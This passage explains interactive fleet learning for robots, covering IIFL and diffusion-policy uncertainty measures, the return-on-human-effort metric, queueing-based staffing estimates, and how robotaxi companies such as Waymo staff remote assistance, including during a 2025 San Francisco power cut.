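Hoque and colleagues suggest two reasons why the margin shrank. Violation risk is harder to estimate from camera images than from a simulator's exact measurements, and people do not always choose the same action in the same situation. If the target is diagonally above the cube, a supervisor may push the cube up and then across, or across and then up. A policy trained on both orders may give each first push a probability of one half. In this task, the program measured uncertainty by the entropy of those probabilities, which is zero bits when one push has a probability of one and one bit when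 two pushes are equally likely. The robot therefore appears uncertain and may call a supervisor even though either push would work.

Disagreement among several networks has the same flaw, because one network may choose up and another across. The problem gets worse with more supervisors, as each may have different habits. These differences generate false requests for help, which is awkward for Goldberg's idea of multiplicity, in which diversity among people is an advantage.

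### Comparing whole distributions

Goldberg's laboratory addressed the problem in a follow-up, Implicit Interactive Fleet Learning (*IIFL*; Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023). *IIFL* drops the assumption that all supervisors behave alike but still assumes that each is close to optimal.

An ordinary policy network outputs one action, and training on two different correct actions pushes it towards their average. If half the demonstrations go left around an obstacle and half go right, the average goes straight into it. IIFL uses an *energy-based model* instead. The network takes a state *s* and a possible action *a* and outputs a number *E*(*s*, *a*), which is low for actions that suit the state. The probability of choosing the action is

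π(*a*|*s*) = e^(−*E*(*s*, *a*)) / *Z*(*s*),

where *Z*(*s*) makes the probabilities add up to one. Left and right can both have low energy while straight ahead has high energy.

To measure uncertainty, the program trains two such models on different samples of the data and compares the probabilities they give to all actions, using a measure called the Jeffreys divergence. At a familiar fork, both models should give left and right about a 50% chance each, so the divergence is near zero, even if one model picks left and the other right. In an unfamiliar place, one might give left a 90% chance and the other only 10%. The divergence would then be about 3.5, which suggests that the robot needs a person.

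Calculating *Z*(*s*) would normally make this very slow, because it requires adding up over every possible action. Datta and colleagues show that it cancels out:

*D* = average of (*E*₂ − *E*₁) over actions drawn from model 1, plus average of (*E*₁ − *E*₂) over actions drawn from model 2.

IIFL only has to draw sample actions from each model and compare their energies. It then assigns supervisors to the most uncertain robots first and stuck robots second, as Fleet-EnsembleDAgger does, instead of using the C.U.R. ordering.

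For the physical test, Datta and colleagues used the pushing task with an obstacle in the middle of each workspace. When both routes to the target were equally long, one supervisor always went clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The supervisors were again authors. The results are averages of three 150-step trials. Return on human effort (ROHE) measures the fleet's performance relative to the human time spent on it.

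| Method | Tasks completed | Hard resets | ROHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no teleoperation | 2.0 | 51.0 | – |
| Energy-based policy, no teleoperation | 20.3 | 35.3 | – |
| Earlier IFL method (Fleet-EnsembleDAgger) | 7.0 | 47.3 | 0.13 |
| IIFL | 36.3 | 37.0 | 0.71 |

IIFL completed about five times as many tasks as the earlier IFL method. Much of this gain came from the type of policy, since the energy-based one completed 20.3 tasks without teleoperation. Help from supervisors added 16 tasks for the energy-based policy but only 5 for the ordinary one. It did not reduce hard resets, perhaps because 150 steps were too few to learn to avoid collisions. The experiment doesn't show how much the new uncertainty measure contributed, because no version combined the energy-based policy with a different way of choosing robots.

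A simulation of cube stacking did compare IIFL with the same energy-based policy using randomly assigned supervisors. Ten supervisor programs used four different grips. IIFL stacked 26.7 cubes, the earlier method stacked 7.0, and the version with random assignment stacked none. This is better evidence that the uncertainty measure directs supervisors to the right robots. But the policies did not learn from the help in this test, so it did not show whether the measure also selects good training data.

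With two grips instead of four, IIFL stacked only 17.7 cubes. The difference may be due to chance, because the two-grip runs had a standard deviation of 11.1 over three seeds. It is therefore weak evidence for multiplicity, the idea that more varied supervisors produce a better fleet. The safer conclusion is that IIFL can tolerate diverse supervisors.

The method needs far more computing than the earlier one. Datta and colleagues found that training steps took 18 times as long, choosing actions took 82 times as long, and estimating uncertainty took 340 times as long. For 100 robots on one graphics processor, choosing the actions took about half a second and estimating uncertainty took about one second, which is fast enough for pushing a block but too slow for a robot that is losing its balance. Using five models instead of two made the uncertainty estimate a better predictor of how far the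 robot's action would be from the expert's, but it took 2.6 times as long.

### Diffusion policies

A *diffusion policy* can also represent several correct actions. During training, the program adds random noise to a person's actions, and a network learns to predict the noise. To act, the robot starts with pure noise and removes it in stages until a usable sequence of actions remains. That sequence might go left or right, but it should not be an average of the two.

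*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses a diffusion policy's training error to decide when the robot should ask for help. Once the robot has planned its actions, the program adds noise to the plan and measures how well the network predicts that noise. The error should be small for a familiar plan in a familiar situation, whichever route the plan takes. The robot asks for help when the error exceeds nearly all the errors on the training data for several steps in a row.

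Lee and colleagues compared this signal with two others on simulated tasks, using the same kind of diffusion policy for all three. They measured how well each signal predicted failure by its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The new signal scored 42.7% higher than disagreement among five policies and 22.6% higher than ThriftyDAgger's signal. It also needs only one policy, which saves computing time. The tests involved one robot at a time, so robots did not compete for supervisors.

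*Diffusion Policy for Interactive Fleet Learning with Scalable Human Supervision*, Shen's 2026 master's thesis at the University of Virginia, extended the approach to fleets. Shen used the same error to set the threshold for requesting help and to choose which robots get the available supervisors. On the Allegro Hand task, the fleet with a diffusion policy succeeded in a larger share of attempts than one with the benchmark's standard network. Shen also found that adjusting the threshold based on the outcomes of attempts kept requests for help closer to the supervision budget. C.U.R.'s policy had been furthest behind the supervisor program on this task, completing only 28% as many cubes. The diffusion policy's success there is encouraging, but a single task cannot show how well the approach would work with other robots or with a varied group of human supervisors.

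## Measuring supervision and choosing the number of supervisors

Robots can complete more tasks when people spend more time helping them, which may explain some of ThriftyDAgger's lead in peg insertion. Hoque and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called *return on human effort* (ROHE) in *Fleet-DAgger*, and Datta and colleagues later used it to evaluate IIFL.

### Return on human effort

For *N* robots and *M* supervisors,

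ROHE = (*M*/*N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

In the experiments, the total reward is the number of tasks the fleet completes. Total human time is the time supervisors spend teleoperating or resetting robots, summed across supervisors and measured in hundreds of steps. The 1 in the denominator avoids division by zero if nobody helps. Apart from the 1, ROHE is the reward per robot divided by the helping time per supervisor.

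Suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 800 tasks and use 200 units of help. Their ROHE is 0.1 × 800/201, or about 0.40. Under a different allocation policy, the same fleet completes 700 tasks with 100 units of help, and its ROHE is 0.1 × 700/101, or about 0.69. The second policy completes an eighth fewer tasks but scores 74% higher. It may well be the better policy if the supervisors have other work to do, but otherwise the fleet loses 100 tasks and gains nothing from the time saved.

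Hoque and colleagues calculate ROHE cumulatively over a run, so a rising curve means that recent successes took less help than earlier ones. C.U.R., their ordering of stuck, uncertain and at-risk robots, had a higher ROHE than the baselines on all three simulated tasks, though its lead was smaller with the robot hand. They report in the abstract that C.U.R. can achieve up to 8.8 times the ROHE of the baselines, without naming the task or baseline. That figure is the largest gap among several comparisons. If it came from the one baseline of the four that gave robots resets but no teleoperation, it would reveal little about which robots to correct.

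The ratio can also mislead when human time is very low. With the robot hand, a version that ranked robots only by uncertainty had a much higher ROHE than C.U.R. early in the run, although it completed very few tasks. Hoque and colleagues inferred that it must have requested almost no help, which made the ratio erratic.

ROHE is a reasonable way to compare allocation policies for a fixed number of people and robots, but a poor guide to how many people to hire, because the factor *M*/*N* can change the score even when each unit of help supports the same number of tasks. Suppose the company in the first example hires ten more supervisors, who do no work. The robots still complete 800 tasks with 200 units of help, but *M*/*N* rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and ROHE doubles to 0.80. If the company instead keeps ten supervisors and doubles its fleet to 200 robots, it might complete 1,600 tasks with 400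 units of help. Each unit of help supports as many tasks as before, yet ROHE falls to 0.20. Hoque and colleagues did not test these cases, but both results follow from the formula.

### What the score leaves out

Supervisors on duty cost money even when no robot needs them, but ROHE counts only the time they spend helping. In the study with three robots and a card game, it would exclude the 260 seconds per session when participants were not teleoperating.

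One alternative is to divide by all the time the company pays for. Over a run of 10,000 steps, the company pays ten supervisors for 1,000 units of time. The first policy in the example would then complete 0.8 tasks per unit and the second 0.7, which reverses their order. Hiring ten more people who sit idle would halve the score instead of doubling it. This measure suits a warehouse with full-time supervisors. ROHE makes more sense if the supervisors do other useful work between requests, or if the company pays only for the minutes of help.

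ROHE also omits switching delay, which ThriftyDAgger's burden formula includes, so many short interventions count the same as a few long ones with the same total number of actions. Actions count the same in the first hour of a shift as in the last, when the supervisor may be tired.

The most serious omission from ROHE is harm. A fall reduces ROHE because a supervisor spends time resetting the robot, which completes fewer tasks in the meantime. But the reduction is the same whether or not the fall injures someone. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives are possible, such as minimising violations where safety is critical. That is a fair reply, but a company would still have to decide how much output to give up to prevent one accident.

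### How many people for a hundred robots

Hoque and colleagues ran C.U.R. with 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 supervisors for 100 robots. In the two walking tasks, the robots fell faster than a single supervisor could stand them up, so that supervisor spent all the time on resets. Larger teams completed more tasks, but the gains shrank, and teams of 25 and 50 performed about equally well. With the robot hand, teams of five or more showed little visible difference.

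A team of ten had the highest ROHE in the walking tasks, though it completed fewer tasks than the larger teams. Since *M*/*N* raises the scores of larger teams, a team of 25 can score lower than a team of ten only if it spends more than 2.5 times as much time helping. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the larger teams gave unnecessary help. However, ten was only the best of the five sizes tested, and the result depends on how long each intervention takes and how often the robots need one.

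They also varied the length of a hard reset from 1 to 500 steps. Longer resets lowered ROHE, led to fewer completed tasks and fewer resets, and left robots idle for longer. Very long minimum teleoperation times also reduced the number of completed tasks.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can help estimate roughly how many supervisors a fleet needs. In the earlier example, a hundred robots have 30 failures an hour in total, and each takes five minutes to fix, which is enough work for two and a half people. If the failures are independent and the repair times vary widely, a standard formula for staffing call centres gives the following averages.

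| People on duty | Wait for help | Robots waiting | Share of staff time spent idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 minutes | 3.5 | 17% |
| 4 | 64 seconds | 0.5 | 38% |
| 5 | 16 seconds | 0.1 | 50% |

Adding a fourth supervisor shortens waits considerably, even though three could in principle do all the work. Short waits depend on supervisors having spare time, and ROHE leaves out the cost of that time. Whether a fifth is worth hiring depends on how much harm a robot can do, or how much work it loses, in the extra 48 seconds of waiting.

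An older measure, *fan-out*, is the number of robots that one person can control. In 2004, Olsen and Wood wrote about how to measure it. In the example above, each robot fails about once every 200 minutes and then needs five minutes of help, so one person could handle at most about 40 robots. With four people on duty, there are actually 25 robots per person. Fan-out is easier than ROHE to relate to a staffing plan, but it leaves out how much the robots accomplish, and it changes as they learn.

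### Staffing in deployed fleets

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. That is about 43 vehicles per person, compared with ten robots per supervisor in the main Fleet-DAgger simulations. But many of Waymo's cars are parked or charging at any one time. The fleet drives just over four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. If the moving cars average 15 to 20 miles an hour, 1,200 to 1,600 are moving at once, or 17 to 23 per person on duty.

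Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 employees working 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and sick leave. That is one employee for every ten vehicles. The same company could therefore report a ratio of 43, about 20 or 10, depending on what it counts.

The job also differs between companies. Aurora (2026), which makes self-driving trucks, and six other companies described their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. Waymo's staff give advice, such as a suggested path around an obstacle, and the car decides whether to follow it. Each exchange typically lasts a few seconds, and the car usually resolves the problem before the person responds. Specially trained Waymo staff can also move a stopped car off a fast road remotely at 2 miles an hour, but they had done this only in training. Staff at Zoox, another robotaxi company, only give advice. Tesla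 lets its staff drive a car directly at up to 10 miles an hour, as a last resort.

Of the seven companies, only Waymo gave a headcount, and it withheld its operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential. All seven refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Without that figure, nobody outside a company can calculate its ROHE. A high number of vehicles per operator could mean either that the cars rarely need help or that they often wait for it.

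A headcount for Tesla would not have been comparable anyway, because almost all of the roughly 42 vehicles in its Austin service were still under human supervision in early 2026, Electrek reported. Regulations can also determine the ratio of supervisors to vehicles. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, though Human Progress notes that they have since loosened this requirement.

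The simulations are even harder to compare with Waymo's operation. A Fleet-DAgger supervisor chooses every action during an intervention and also picks up fallen robots, while Waymo's remote staff answer questions and other workers collect stranded cars. A car that needs help can often stop and wait for it, which a walking robot can't do while losing its balance. The simulated robots were also still learning their task. So Waymo's higher ratio is not evidence that ten supervisors were too many for the simulated fleet, or that Waymo's staff are better organised.

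Real fleets learn from the help they get. Motional, another robotaxi developer, wrote in its letter that routes its staff review can become training data for the whole fleet. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Motional attributes the drop to better lane changing and avoidance, but the share could also have fallen because other kinds of requests became more common, and Motional did not give the total number of interactions. Waymo wrote that its requests per mile had fallen materially but did not give a number.

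Companies also have to plan for fatigue. May Mobility gives its remote staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks and has a procedure for reporting fatigue. Neither letter includes evidence of how performance changes over a shift, which a company would need to adjust ROHE for fatigue.

Even brief advice can cause harm. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. Under ROHE, this would count as a few seconds of human time and perhaps a completed trip.

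### When many robots ask at once

The queueing estimate assumes that robots need help independently of one another, but a single event can make many of them need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that they can go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But so many requests came in at about the same time that a backlog built up, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion.

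Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that the first lights failed around noon, but requests did not far exceed their usual level until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

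The hundred robots in the queueing example would be just as vulnerable. Four people can normally reach a failed robot in about a minute, but if a power cut stopped all hundred at once, the same four would need more than two hours to deal with them. Employing enough people to handle such an outage quickly would leave most of them idle the rest of the year. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the San Francisco stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

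Some of the robotaxis were also blocking one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that staff may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if they treat each car as independent. The interactive fleet learning model also treats its robots as independent, so a Fleet-DAgger score would not reflect that helping one robot could release five more.

Waymo's remedies mostly reduce the number of requests. It now gets an alert when questions about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. This is similar to raising a robot's threshold for requesting help, and has the same risk that a car will go ahead when it should have made a request. Zoox wrote in its letter to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more people,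 moves work to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available.
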